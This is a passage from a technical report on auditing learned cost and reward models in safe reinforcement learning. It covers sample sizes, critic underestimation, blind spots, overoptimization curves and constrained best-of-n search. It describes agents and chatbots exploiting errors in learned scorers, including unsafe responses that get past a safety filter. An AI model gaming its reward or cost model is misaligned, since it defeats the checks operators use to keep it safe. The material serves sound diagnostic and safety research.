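Labels that the training method requests for itself are also a poor substitute. Chirra and colleagues send novel runs to their evaluator, which is useful for teaching a classifier, but the average cost of those runs is not the average cost of the policy.

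Stored test data have a different defect because they come from earlier policies. If the operators collected their test clips before the robot discovered the low-shelf aisles, few of the clips show a crouching worker. The classifier's accuracy on them would stay the same while the robot spent more time in those aisles.

If the operators audit twenty checkpoints and deploy the one with the lowest measured cost, its true cost is probably higher than measured because of the optimizer's curse. They need to run new episodes with that checkpoint to get an unbiased estimate.

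### How many episodes to sample

Suppose a fraction p of episodes contains a violation. The probability that n independent episodes contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If an audit of n episodes finds no violations, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true violation rate is about 3/n, because an audit would come up clean less than 5% of the time if the rate were higher. The bound is therefore about 1% after 300 clean episodes and about one in 1,000 after 3,000. It rises to about 4.7/n if the audit finds one violation and about 6.3/n if it finds two.

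The same arithmetic gives the chance of missing a rare event. If something happens in 1% of episodes, an audit of 100 episodes has a 37% chance of containing no example of it. The calculation assumes that the episodes are independent, so a thousand clips from one afternoon, with the same workers in the same aisles, provide far less evidence than a thousand independent episodes.

Detecting a change takes more data than bounding a rate. The operators need about 600 episodes at each of two checkpoints to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the violation rate from 1% to 3%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If they run twenty independent tests of this kind and the rate never changes, they have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. A jump at one checkpoint is therefore a reason to sample that checkpoint again.

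For average cost, the precision depends on how much the gap varies between episodes. If its standard deviation across hours is four seconds, an audit of 100 hours measures the average gap to within about 0.8 seconds. The low-shelf route adds three unregistered seconds to each hour in which the robot uses it, so the average would not reveal the route until the robot was using it in roughly a quarter of its hours. A plot of individual episodes can reveal it sooner, because an hour with three seconds of danger and a predicted cost of zero stands out.

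### Measured underestimation in cost critics

Most published comparisons of this kind concern the cost critic, which estimates the total cost still to come. The difference between the true total and the critic's estimate has two sources:

true total − critic's estimate = (true total − cost model's total) + (cost model's total − critic's estimate)

The first bracket is the gap, and the second is the critic's own error. Operators can separate them by adding up the cost model's scores over the recorded episode. They should discount both sides the same way. A cost of 25 spread evenly over 1,000 steps comes to about 2.5 with a discount factor of 0.99, so comparing a discounted estimate with an undiscounted total would show a large gap even if the estimate were correct.

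Gao and colleagues observed the underestimation described earlier in simulated robots that navigate around hazards or run under a speed limit. They tested constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy, and PID Lagrangian, which sets the multiplier from the current violation, its running total and its rate of change. With both algorithms, the critics' estimates for various states were significantly lower than the discounted average costs under the current policy.

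Their explanation starts from the update rule of Q-learning, in which a critic learns the cost of an action partly from its own estimate for the next state:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [c + γ min Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here Q(s, a) is the estimated total cost of taking action a in state s, s′ is the next state, and the minimum runs over the actions a′ available there. If each estimate contains noise ε that averages zero, the optimizer's curse applies to the minimum:

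E[min (Q(s′, a′) + ε)] ≤ min Q(s′, a′)

The low value then becomes part of the target for the previous state, so the error accumulates. If the minimum were too low by b at every step, the total underestimate would settle at γb/(1 − γ), which is 99b for γ = 0.99.

CPO and PID Lagrangian adjust the policy gradually rather than searching for the lowest-cost action in this way, so the argument needs a second step, which Gao and colleagues adapt from earlier work on reward. This step compares two small policy updates, one that follows the estimated costs and one that follows the true costs. The first policy has the lower estimated cost, and the second has the lower true cost. If the second policy's estimated cost is no higher than its true cost, then the first policy's estimated cost is also no higher than its own true cost.

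The measurements fit this account but don't establish it, because it predicts only the sign of the error, not its size, and several other mechanisms produce the same sign. A critic trained on earlier, safer episodes will underestimate cost whenever cost is rising. A critic trained on little data from one dangerous region may underestimate the cost there in every training run, which would be a blind spot.

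Two further results from the same experiments suggest that independent noise does not fully explain the underestimation. Gao and colleagues trained two critics and used the higher of their estimates. This reduced the underestimation but did not remove it, and they attribute the remainder to correlation between the two networks. Their method, MICE, stores unsafe states the agent has visited and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them. It brought the estimates close to the true values. When they replaced this extra cost with a constant, a value of 5 led to more violations than a value of 3. This hints that where the correction is applied matters as well as its size, which would be expected if the critic's error differed from region to region.

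Wu and colleagues found severe cost underestimation in SAC-Lagrangian, another algorithm, which reuses stored data from earlier policies. They compared its estimates on two tasks with average costs over 100 episodes. Adding two standard deviations, as in the correction described earlier, turned the estimate into an approximate upper bound on the true value. This result is consistent with scatter between networks causing the underestimation, but a large enough addition would raise the estimate above the true value whatever the cause. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) gives the same noise argument for agents that learn entirely from stored data. Li and colleagues treat the bias as an established problem. To counter it, they pool the ranges of possible costs predicted by several critics and discard the lowest predictions.

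The choice of estimator can change how safe the trained agent is on the same task. *SB-TRPO* (2025) compares estimates based on the costs of whole episodes with estimates that rely on a learned critic. On a task where a simulated car drives to a goal, the probability of a safe result was 0.66 with whole episodes and 0.40 with the critic. But the agents trained with the critic also earned about four times the reward, and a slightly stronger safety setting raised their probability of a safe result to 0.62 at a much lower reward. Much of the difference may therefore come from how the agents traded reward against safety.

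It is uncertain how much of this carries over to a cost classifier. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the environment supplied the cost of each step without noise, so the first bracket was zero and all the error came from the critic. A classifier trained on labels also lacks the critic's feedback loop. The agent still selects among the classifier's scores, but these experiments don't show how large the resulting optimizer's curse would be. They also had no cost model, so they couldn't have revealed a blind spot in one.

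### A world model with an accurate cost predictor

Shmueli and Shperberg's system is a closer comparison because it includes a learned cost predictor. Their agents practise in a world model, a learned simulator that predicts what will happen next and what it will cost. In 18 training runs, Shmueli and Shperberg compared the cost of 14 simulated steps with the real cost over a window of the same length. The simulated cost was too low in 17 runs. In the two settings that used the learned multiplier, a StarCraft battle and a two-legged running robot, it was about a third too low on average. On the robot, however, the shortfall ranged from 4% to 68% over only three runs.

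The cost predictor was responsible for little of this. On stored data from the battle, its average error was less than 1% of the real cost. The authors prove that the discounted difference between real and simulated cost is exactly

Σ γᵗ (B_c(t) + γ B_V(t))

where B_c is the average error in the cost of the current step and B_V is the error in the remaining cost that comes from predicting the wrong next state. Both averages run over states that the real system visits. In the battle, their estimate of B_V was positive in all three runs. The model's predictions of where the units would go next were too favourable.

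Operators who compare simulated cost with real cost could easily mistake such an error for a fault in the cost model. Scoring the recorded real states avoids this mistake. But the average of less than 1% doesn't rule out faults in the cost predictor. Losing a unit is rare, and Shmueli and Shperberg have not measured how often the predictor anticipates the steps on which it happens. Missed losses and small overestimates on quiet steps could cancel out in the average.

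### When the cost model never saw the unsafe event

An appendix to the same paper gives a minimal example of a blind spot that no multiplier can correct. The agent chooses once between two actions, and the cost limit is zero.

| Action | Reward | True cost | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The unsafe event never appeared in the training data, so the model predicts no cost for either action. With a multiplier λ, the agent values the unsafe action at 1 − λ × 0 = 1 and the safe one at 0, so it picks the unsafe action however large λ becomes. The multiplier in Shmueli and Shperberg's system responds to measured cost, so it rises by its step size α after every episode, without limit, but the behaviour doesn't change. Measuring true cost detects the violation, but the agent still chooses using predicted costs, which are the same for both actions.

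Most of the designs described earlier update the multiplier using predicted cost. In this example, predicted cost equals the limit, so their multiplier would never move, and only an audit would reveal the blind spot. In the other design, the same blind spot makes the multiplier climb without effect.

If the model in the example predicted a cost of 0.1 for the unsafe action, instead of missing the cost entirely, the agent would value that action at 1 − 0.1λ and abandon it once λ passed 10. With a step size of 0.01, this would take about 1,000 updates. Until then, the curves would look exactly like those of the blind model.

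A multiplier can also just be rising too slowly. On the running robot with a cost limit of 5, Shmueli and Shperberg's learned multiplier left the average cost at 18.2. When they held the multiplier at 1 throughout training, the average cost was 0.6 in one set of runs and 2.4 in another, with almost the same reward. The cost predictions were therefore already good enough to keep the agent under the limit.

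Operators can run this test by training a copy of the agent with a higher fixed multiplier and auditing the result. If true cost falls along with predicted cost, the cost model can detect the danger. If only predicted cost falls, a blind spot is likely. Operators should raise the multiplier in moderate steps, because too high a value can cause other failures. In the StarCraft battle, where unfinished battles also incur a cost, agents trained with a multiplier of 5 avoided combat until time ran out and incurred the maximum cost of 8, compared with an average of 5.28 for agents that ignored cost.

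### Cost inferred from feedback

Chirra and colleagues' idealized classifier errs only towards caution. Suppose a safe stretch of road appears in 100 segments, 60 of which contain a violation somewhere else. The classifier gives the stretch a 40% probability of being safe and, since that is below one half, counts it as unsafe. A truly unsafe state never appears in a segment labelled safe, so the classifier gives it zero probability of being safe. With full coverage and correct labels, the gap is therefore zero or negative.

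In the experiments, inferred cost closely followed true cost on a navigation task where the evaluator labelled single states. It was slightly too high on a task of driving in a circle, where the evaluator labelled whole runs. Four harder tasks had a limit above zero. The trained agents' true cost stayed below the limit in three of them and reached 41.25 against a limit of 40 in the fourth. An agent trained on the true cost also exceeded the limit in that task, reaching 41.67 in its best run, so the excess does not necessarily come from the cost model.

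Chirra and colleagues also froze a cost model trained with a simple robot and used it to train a four-legged one, with no new feedback. On the navigation task, the second robot's true cost averaged 37.3 against a limit of 40. This is mild evidence that an agent does not always find a blind spot in a fixed cost model. However, there were only three runs per task, and the model used only features of the surroundings, which both robots perceived in the same way. All the feedback in the paper also came from a script that knew the true cost and did not make the mistakes that human reviewers make.

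A cautious cost model makes the average gap harder to interpret, because false alarms offset missed violations. If the warehouse classifier raises four seconds of false alarms per hour in crowded aisles and misses three seconds of violations among the low shelves, the average gap is −1 and the model seems safe. As the robot learns to avoid the places that raise false alarms, the gap rises towards +3, even if the robot spends no more time among the low shelves. The separate curve for missed violations would stay level, which shows that the exploitation has not grown.

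Chirra and colleagues raised the cost limit on the circle task to recover reward lost to caution, and reward improved. Their safety guarantee holds only if the increase is no larger than the cost overestimate, which they could not calculate in advance. An audit can measure the overestimate for a given policy, but raising the limit changes the policy, so operators have to measure it again afterwards.

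### Reading the curves

If the agent is exploiting noise in the cost model, the gap between predicted and true cost should widen gradually while the agent is over its limit and true cost is falling. After that, the gap should stay steady, or grow slowly if riskier behaviour earns more reward.

The usual sign of a blind spot is a sudden rise in true cost while predicted cost stays constant. Suppose the robot starts by spending its two permitted seconds per hour in ordinary aisles. When it discovers the low-shelf route, the classifier stops counting some of those seconds, so the multiplier falls and the robot can take more risks elsewhere, until predicted cost returns to two seconds. True cost settles at about five seconds, two that the classifier registers and three that it misses. The change is likely to start slowly, because a robot that rarely takes the route has few chances to learn that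 it is advantageous, and then to speed up as the robot takes the route more often.

Neither smooth growth nor a sudden jump in the gap between predicted and true cost is conclusive. A robot that drives a little faster each week may enter a blind spot so gradually that the gap grows smoothly. Noise can produce a jump if its errors are heavy-tailed, or if the agent memorizes a single large error.

Critic lag is one of three ordinary features of training that can also produce these shapes. A critic fitted to older episodes underestimates cost when cost is rising and overestimates it when cost is falling. This apparent gap disappears when the operators replace the critic's estimate with the cost model's total for the recorded episode.

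Policy drift is harder to remove. As the policy changes, the agent visits different states, some of which may have noisier scores without containing a blind spot. The surroundings can also change, for example when a new shift brings more people onto the floor. To tell the two apart, the operators can rerun an old checkpoint under present conditions. If its true cost has also risen, the warehouse has changed. When the cost model is being retrained, they should also score the new episodes with an early copy of it to distinguish changes in the model from changes in behaviour. To find out whether the agent's optimization is driving the gap, they need to vary the search while holding everything else fixed.

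Multiplier oscillation can produce the most alarming curve. In Shmueli and Shperberg's runs with a four-legged robot and a limit of 25, average cost was 6.8 after 500,000 steps, 82.9 after 800,000 and 17.4 after a million. The cost predictor was accurate on the training data throughout, with an average error of about 3% of peak cost. The multiplier had stayed near zero while the robot was slow, and it took time to rise once the robot began to run too fast. The small errors near the limit that Wu and colleagues warn about can make such swings worse. Predicted and true cost rise and fall together in an oscillation, whereas a blind spot makes them diverge.

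| Curves during training | Most likely cause | What can imitate it |
|---|---|---|
| Gap widens smoothly while true cost falls | Noise | Gradual entry into a blind spot |
| True cost jumps while predicted cost stays level | Blind spot | Changed surroundings, too few episodes, one memorized error |
| Both costs jump and later return | Slow or oscillating multiplier | A temporary change in the task |
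| Error is positive while cost rises and negative while it falls | Critic lag | Delayed retraining of the cost model |
| Multiplier fed with true cost keeps rising and true cost doesn't respond | Blind spot | Multiplier step too small |
| Predicted cost stays above true cost | Cautious cost model | False alarms that hide missed violations |

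## Varying how hard the agent searches

Tracking costs during training can show that the gap is growing, but not whether the agent's optimization is causing it. To test this, the operators freeze the cost model, run the agent at several search budgets, and measure true cost at each one. As in the earlier worked example, if the agent minimizes predicted cost, true cost should keep falling as the search budget grows if the errors are light-tailed noise, but should eventually rise if the search can reach a blind spot.

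### Setting up the sweep

For a planner that scores n candidate routes and takes the best one, the sweep needs no retraining. The operators draw one large pool of m routes for each starting situation, score them all with the frozen cost model, and work out what the agent would have picked from a smaller sample. If they rank the pool from lowest to highest predicted cost, the route in place j is the best of a random sample of n with probability

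C(m − j, n − 1) / C(m, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Weighting the true costs by these probabilities gives an unbiased estimate for every n up to m. It also saves auditing. With a pool of 1,000 routes and n = 100, the 44 best-scored routes carry 99% of the weight, so reviewers can skip nearly all the others.

As n approaches m, the estimate depends on only a few routes, so a single situation can be very misleading. In a language-model experiment of this type, Gao and colleagues list the answers chosen for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 candidates, the chosen answer was "A sponge", with a true score of 0.48. With 100 to 1,000 candidates it was a description of a tornado, at −0.34, and with 30,000 it was an answer about potholes, at 0.55. The curves in their paper are smooth only after averaging over many questions.

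### Measuring the amount of search

Operators can rank budgets within one planner by n alone. To describe search more generally, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the agent's behaviour has moved from a starting policy. It is the average of log(π(x)/π₀(x)) over the choices x that the agent makes, where π is the agent's policy and π₀ is the starting policy.

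For best-of-n the distance follows from n alone. Let u be the share of the starting policy's candidates that score worse than a given candidate. Under the starting policy, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n candidates has density nuⁿ⁻¹, so

KL = E[log n + (n − 1) log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n

because log u averages −1/n for the winner. The distance is 1.4 for 10 candidates, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000. It grows so slowly that 60,000 candidates only bring it to 10.

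This formula is an upper bound, as *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved, although many papers treat it as exact. It is accurate when the starting policy rarely produces the same candidate twice, but can be far too high otherwise. With two equally likely outputs, the true distance never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, however large n becomes. For a robot choosing among 12 equally likely routes, the limit is log 12, about 2.5, which the formula exceeds once n reaches 32.

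The same KL distance can also reflect different amounts of search in different optimizers. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement. They point out that some policy changes affect neither the predicted nor the true score, so they add distance without adding search, while a small, well-aimed change can have a large effect. Even two uses of best-of-n may not be comparable. A robot that takes the best of 10 actions at each of 100 steps moves a distance of about 140 over the episode. To move that far by picking the best whole episode, it would have to choose among about 10⁶¹ of them. Operators should therefore compare budgets within one optimizer, or compare optimizers at equal predicted cost. When Gao and colleagues compared their two methods by predicted score instead of distance, the curves looked much more alike.

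### Gold and proxy reward models

These examples come from a 2022 study by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, which founded this line of work. (A different team measured cost critics.) The study tested how far one can optimize against a reward model before the answers get worse. Paying people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for them. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those comparisons. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and recorded the gold score, which corresponds to true cost with the sign reversed.

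The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL distance, Gao and colleagues fitted the gain in gold score with

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants for a given proxy and method. The second formula has infinite slope at zero, so it cannot be right for very small distances. The first passed a hard test. They chose it using data up to n = 1,000 and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

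In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or about 150 candidates, where the gain is 1. The gain is still 0.95 at 1,000 candidates, but drops to 0.66 at 60,000. Anyone who stopped at 1,000 would probably report a plateau, even though the score is already falling.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they held up better under search. More training data also helped. A larger language model did not exploit the proxy more. Models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at almost the same distance and with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This comparison covers only two sizes, but it suggests that the search budget and the agent's general ability are separate things to vary.

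### What alpha and beta measure

If the cost model's errors are only normal noise, predicted cost and true cost both fall in nearly straight lines when plotted against d, and the ratio of their slopes is the shrinkage fraction k. In the earlier worked example, where true cost and error vary equally, predicted cost falls by 1.84, 1.87 and 1.89 per unit of d at 10, 100 and 1,000 candidates, and true cost falls by half as much.

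In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the proxy score also grew roughly in proportion to d. They interpret the gap between the proxy's slope and the smaller α as regression to the mean. Because k is always positive, this regression cannot make the true score fall as d grows, so the reversal rules out the normal-noise model. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal, and most of the β term, to failures outside the proxy's training distribution. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

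This reading is plausible, but the fits do not establish it. Heavy-tailed errors can also reverse a curve, as can noise that is larger in some regions than in others. Alpha may also include error that isn't noise. The gold model labelled every pair consistently, so the shortfall can't come from mislabelled pairs. Gao and colleagues note that a proxy would produce a shortfall of the same shape if it rewarded a feature that accompanies quality but doesn't cause it. Every retrained proxy might learn that feature, and an agent can steer towards it, so the resulting error would not be noise by the definitions used for cost models. A straight but shallow line therefore shows that search still helps, but not that the remaining error is random.

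### Refreshing the model between rounds

Suppose the developers stop k times on the way to distance d, collect new labels on the current policy's outputs, and train a new proxy. Each round then covers a distance of d/k, and the total gain under reinforcement learning is

k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Refreshing the model on the agent's own behaviour adds βd log k and leaves the α term unchanged. It would therefore work as a diagnostic, since a loss that shrinks after refreshing would belong to the out-of-distribution part and one that stays would belong to the regression part.

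However, Gao and colleagues assumed that α and β stay the same from round to round and that distances add up, so their result that refreshing the proxy has no effect on α follows from these assumptions. If each new proxy is also trained on more labels than the last, its noise should fall and α should rise.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a similar gold model, mostly with eight random seeds per method. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, but the gains levelled off after about three and some overoptimization remained. Pooling the data from all rounds worked best, but a pooled dataset is both larger and closer to what the policy now does, so this result doesn't separate the two causes. Other runs are more informative because they kept the dataset the same size, either by using only the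 newest labels or by sampling from all the rounds. These runs also did substantially better than the first round. Their gold scores stayed positive at distances above about 200, where the first-round policy's had turned negative. The source of the labels evidently mattered as well as their number, as one would expect if β reflects blind spots.

The additive distance performed worse. The most robust runs restarted from the original policy each round. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest policy, the policy could not recover after overoptimizing, and its mean gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

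To copy the equal-size comparison, the warehouse operators can replace some of the old clips with the same number from the robot's own routes, retrain the model, and repeat the sweep. If the true cost no longer rises, the old model was probably wrong about places the search had reached.

### When the labels run out

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons in the training data and a KL distance of K, the achievable gain in true reward grows like

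√min(log M, K)

Aouad and colleagues derive it from a model in which every possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and only a fraction p of the responses are relevant to a given prompt. A policy that moves a distance K from a starting policy that ignores reward can gain at most σ√(2K). The data set a second ceiling, because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and contain no information about the rest, so choosing one of the rest gains nothing on average. At best, a policy finds the highest of roughly 2pM normal variables, which is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) better than average. They then construct a case that comes close to these ceilings by comparing every pair within a set of about √(2M) responses and picking the highest-ranked one available. They conclude that optimizing against a reward model is much like choosing among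 normal variables using noisy comparisons.

Their experiment used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. For each of ten dataset sizes between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they searched through up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts. The square root of log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best gain with noise-free labels, and about 95% to 96% when random noise had changed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root did almost as well with noise-free labels and slightly better with noisy ones, so the evidence for the square root comes mostly from the larger proxies.

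The fit doesn't show whether this result supports a noise-only account, even though the model consists only of normal variables and imperfect comparisons. The answer depends on what happens to true reward after its peak, but Aouad and colleagues fitted only the highest gain that any budget achieved. A curve that levels off can have the same maximum as one that collapses. They also plot whole curves for four dataset sizes, but draw no conclusion in the text about their shape beyond the peak.

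The theory predicts a plateau. Its proxy gives each response the average true reward implied by the data, so predicted and true reward agree on average and extra search can't do harm. Smith and Winkler recommend this correction for the optimizer's curse. A real proxy may give erratic scores to responses unlike any in its data. A harder search would then pick more of these responses, and since their true reward is average, true reward would fall back towards its starting level but not below it. A plateau would therefore fit noise alone, and a partial fall would fit noise that is worse where data are scarce. A fall below the starting level would need errors that favour bad responses.

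The law is also too loose for operators to use in deciding when to stop searching. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the theory's two bounds put the end of useful search between about 2,100 and 1.6 million candidates. A smaller p lowers both figures by an unknown amount.

### Adding candidates under a cost limit

All these experiments concern an agent that maximizes a single score. A constrained agent instead chooses the plan with the highest reward among those whose predicted cost is low enough, so adding candidate plans tests the reward model and the cost model at once.

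In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) drew 256 responses from a chatbot to each of 714 harmful requests. They discarded the responses that a learned safety filter rejected and returned the remaining one that a reward model scored highest. They treated a second classifier's labels as the true safety of each response. As the number of candidates rose from 1 to 256, the share of returned responses that were unsafe rose from 9.1% to 13.4%. With a different reward model, the share fell to 6.8% instead. The candidates, the filter and the safety labels were the same in both cases.

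They also split the unsafe results into two kinds. With 256 candidates, no safe response passed the filter in 1.6% of cases for both reward models. In the other unsafe cases, a safe response was available but an unsafe one had a higher reward. This happened in 11.7% of cases with the first reward model and 5.3% with the second, which accounts for the whole difference between their unsafe rates.

A rise in violations as the agent searches harder shows that some of the plans the cost model wrongly admits have high reward, but not whether it admits them because of noise or a blind spot. Wachi and colleagues include a useful control, choosing at random among the candidates that pass. In their simplified example, where 1% of candidates are unsafe but pass the filter, random choice kept the violation rate near the base rate of 2.5% at every budget, while choosing by learned reward raised it from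 2.3% with one candidate to 99.96% with 8,192.

### Tightening the limit

Operators can adapt the same control into a test that doesn't use reward. They choose at random among the plans that pass, then lower the limit step by step. The table applies this test to the earlier example, in which one candidate in 1,000 has a predicted cost of −8 and a true cost of +3.

| Limit on predicted cost | True cost, noise only | Share of passing plans in the blind spot | True cost, with blind spot |
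|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.92 | 0.4% | −0.90 |
| −2 | −1.32 | 1.3% | −1.27 |
| −3 | −1.75 | 5.6% | −1.49 |
| −4 | −2.21 | 30% | −0.65 |
| −5 | −2.68 | 83% | +2.04 |

Lowering the limit reveals this blind spot, but adding candidates at a fixed limit of −1 never would. If the cost model had only noise, each step down would make the agent safer. Here, each step removes ordinary plans while the plans in the blind spot always pass, so their share grows until they dominate.

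Lowering the average-cost limit for an agent trained with a Lagrange multiplier raises the multiplier, so operators can interpret the result as they would in the earlier test with a higher fixed multiplier. In the two-action example by Shmueli and Shperberg, true cost would not change, and for the warehouse robot it may rise. If the model underestimates every cost by the same amount, more search cannot cause a decline, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes. Under a limit, this error lets extra plans through, but lowering the limit by the same amount cancels it.

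Training for longer is the third way to increase search, and the hardest to interpret. The operators have to keep the cost model frozen, and they should start each run from the same policy. They also need to report the multiplier, since training puts little pressure on an agent within its limit to lower its predicted cost further. A penalty on KL distance is not an independent check, because in the experiments of Gao and colleagues it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although they suspect that this depends on the training settings.

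### Removing the cost of search itself

Hard search can also do damage when the scores are perfect. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) varied the temperature of a robot planner, using both a learned reward and the true one. On a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, going from gentle to hard search raised the true return from 884 to 980 with the perfect scorer and lowered it from 480 to 262 with the learned one, so the learned scorer was clearly at fault. On a one-legged robot called Hopper, the return fell with both scorers, from 468 to 356 with the learned one and from 575 to 396 with the perfect one. Without the perfect scorer's result, the learned scorer's drop would look like the HalfCheetah failure. In most of the runs with harder search, Hopper fell over before the episode ended, a danger beyond the 20 steps the planner could look ahead.

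The control for a cost model is to repeat every search budget with the agent planning on true cost. This is easy in a simulator. In the warehouse, reviewers could label a full pool of candidate routes, and the operators could then select routes by those labels. If true cost still rises as the budget grows, the cause is the planner or its horizon. The control can also show that a curve is flat because the robot is already nearly safe. The time it spends too close to a person cannot fall below zero, so even a perfect cost model could barely reduce it further.

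The planner's model of movement needs the same care. *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026) tested one planner with several kinds of error. The planner broke the constraints in three of five runs when it had exact distances to an obstacle and a boundary but the wrong speed in its model of movement. Random noise in the distances made it too cautious to reach its goal. Bakshi and Bose avoided the problem in their main experiments by planning with the simulator's true dynamics, so errors about movement could not be mistaken for errors in the scorer.

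### Reading the shape of the curve

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four shapes that true reward can take as search increases: a steady rise, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, and an immediate fall. It also states a theorem that best-of-n allows at most one turning point for any bounded true reward. The theorem is too strong, as a counterexample shows. Suppose the best-scored 10% of plans are safe, except for those in a blind spot between the top 1% and the top 0.01%, and all other plans are unsafe. The chance that the agent's choice is safe is then 9% with one candidate, 70% with 20, 10% with 1,000 and almost 100% with 100,000. Because the curve can turn more than once, operators should test the search budget they mean to use rather than extrapolate from other budgets.

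These interpretations assume that the agent minimizes predicted cost and that any loss the perfect scorer also shows has been subtracted. A steady fall in true cost as the agent searches harder supports noise, at least over the range tested. Flattening is the least informative result because it can mean that the labels have run out, that errors are heavy-tailed, or that the curve is at a shallow turning point. If true cost falls and then rises, that rules out light-tailed noise that is independent of true cost and equally large everywhere. If it also ends up above the true cost of randomly chosen candidates, a blind spot becomes the leading explanation.

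A jump suggests that the search has found a distinct region, especially if separate searches end in two clusters. The budget at which the jump occurs indicates the region's rough size. If half the searches land there at n candidates, the region makes up about 0.69/n of the proposals, so a jump at 700 candidates suggests a region that supplies about one proposal in 1,000. A single huge error could produce the same jump from one starting situation, so the operators should repeat the search from others and check whether it keeps finding the same kind of state.

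### How many budgets and runs

The range of budgets matters more than their number. A search needs about 3,000 candidates to have a 95% chance of including one from a region that supplies one proposal in 1,000. A sweep that stops at 100 would miss that region nine times out of ten. At least three budgets are needed to show whether a trend reverses, and doubling or tripling the budget at each step covers a wide range with few budgets. The nine budgets used by Wachi and colleagues are a reasonable model for a planner. For training runs, where each budget requires training another agent, operators may only be able to test four or five.

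The number of repeats needed depends on the size of the change to be detected. In the worked example with a blind spot, about 13 independent searches at each budget give an 80% chance of detecting the rise in true cost between 100 and 1,000 candidates. Without the blind spot, true cost falls by only about half a point over the same range. Distinguishing that from a flat line takes about 34 searches at each budget. Bakshi and Bose used 10 to 20 runs per setting, which is enough to detect a large reversal but too few to detect a slight slope.

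Repeated runs need new situations and separately trained cost models. Resampling one pool of candidates smooths the curve but adds no new situations, and training 20 agents against one cost model tests only that model's errors. Bakshi and Bose trained five scorers on each set of labels and ran each from two starting states. Khalaf and colleagues trained each of their proxies with four random seeds. If true cost turns upwards with one cost model but keeps falling with another of the same kind, the upturn comes from an accident in training the first model, though an agent that has only that model can still exploit the resulting error.

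## Testing the cost model on the agent's own proposals

A sweep over search budgets reveals harm only once the agent has searched hard enough to cause it, and operators would rather know beforehand. The usual check is held-out accuracy, the share of labels set aside before training that the model predicts correctly, but this is a poor guide to how the model performs under search. A better guide is how well the model ranks the agent's proposals, which are the candidate plans the agent compares at a given moment. The most direct evidence comes from Bakshi and Bose, whose perfect-scorer control helped separate planner faults from scorer faults in the Hopper example.

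### A planner that searches against a learned score

Their planner starts each time step from the plan that a cloned policy, a network trained to imitate earlier behaviour, would follow for the next 20 steps. It adds random noise to that plan 256 times, scores the 256 proposals, and averages them, giving each a weight proportional to

exp(score / τ)

The planner then executes the first action of the averaged plan and starts again. The temperature τ sets the strength of the search. At τ = 3, which Bakshi and Bose call gentle search, the weights are fairly even. At τ = 0.01, which they call hard search, nearly all the weight goes to the top proposal, so the planner is close to best-of-n with n = 256. At a very high temperature, all proposals count equally and there is no search.

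The scorer is a small network that learns to predict which of two recorded segments is better from labelled pairs. Crowd workers had labelled 2,000 pairs for each of the two running robots, and their labels matched the true ranking on 73% of the HalfCheetah pairs and 64% of the Hopper pairs. For a simulated arm that opens a drawer, slides a plate or opens a window, an artificial labeller with deliberate errors labelled up to 2,000 pairs and matched the true ranking on 86–88% of them. Bakshi and Bose also labelled several hundred drawer and plate pairs themselves, watching the two clips side by side without knowing which had the higher true return (the total true reward). They held out a tenth of each set of pairs for testing and trained their five scorers on the rest.

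### High accuracy and a closed drawer

The cloned policy already succeeded every time on the drawer and plate tasks. The table gives the average true return, with the number of successful runs in brackets.

| Task and labels | Cloned policy | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search, perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, 500 synthetic | 898 (10 of 10) | 707 (18 of 20) | 504 (11 of 20) | 1,090 (10 of 10) |
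| Drawer, 300 human | 898 (10 of 10) | 851 (20 of 20) | 216 (0 of 20) | 1,090 (10 of 10) |
| Plate, 500 synthetic | 1,111 (10 of 10) | 950 (20 of 20) | 436 (15 of 20) | 1,139 (10 of 10) |

The scorers trained on human labels had the highest held-out accuracy in the study, 0.97, but gave the worst results when the agent planned against them. At every temperature of 0.1 or below, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs. The 0.97 is rough because the held-out set was only 30 of the 300 pairs. The labels themselves were good, agreeing with the true ranking 97.6% of the time when the labeller chose a winner.

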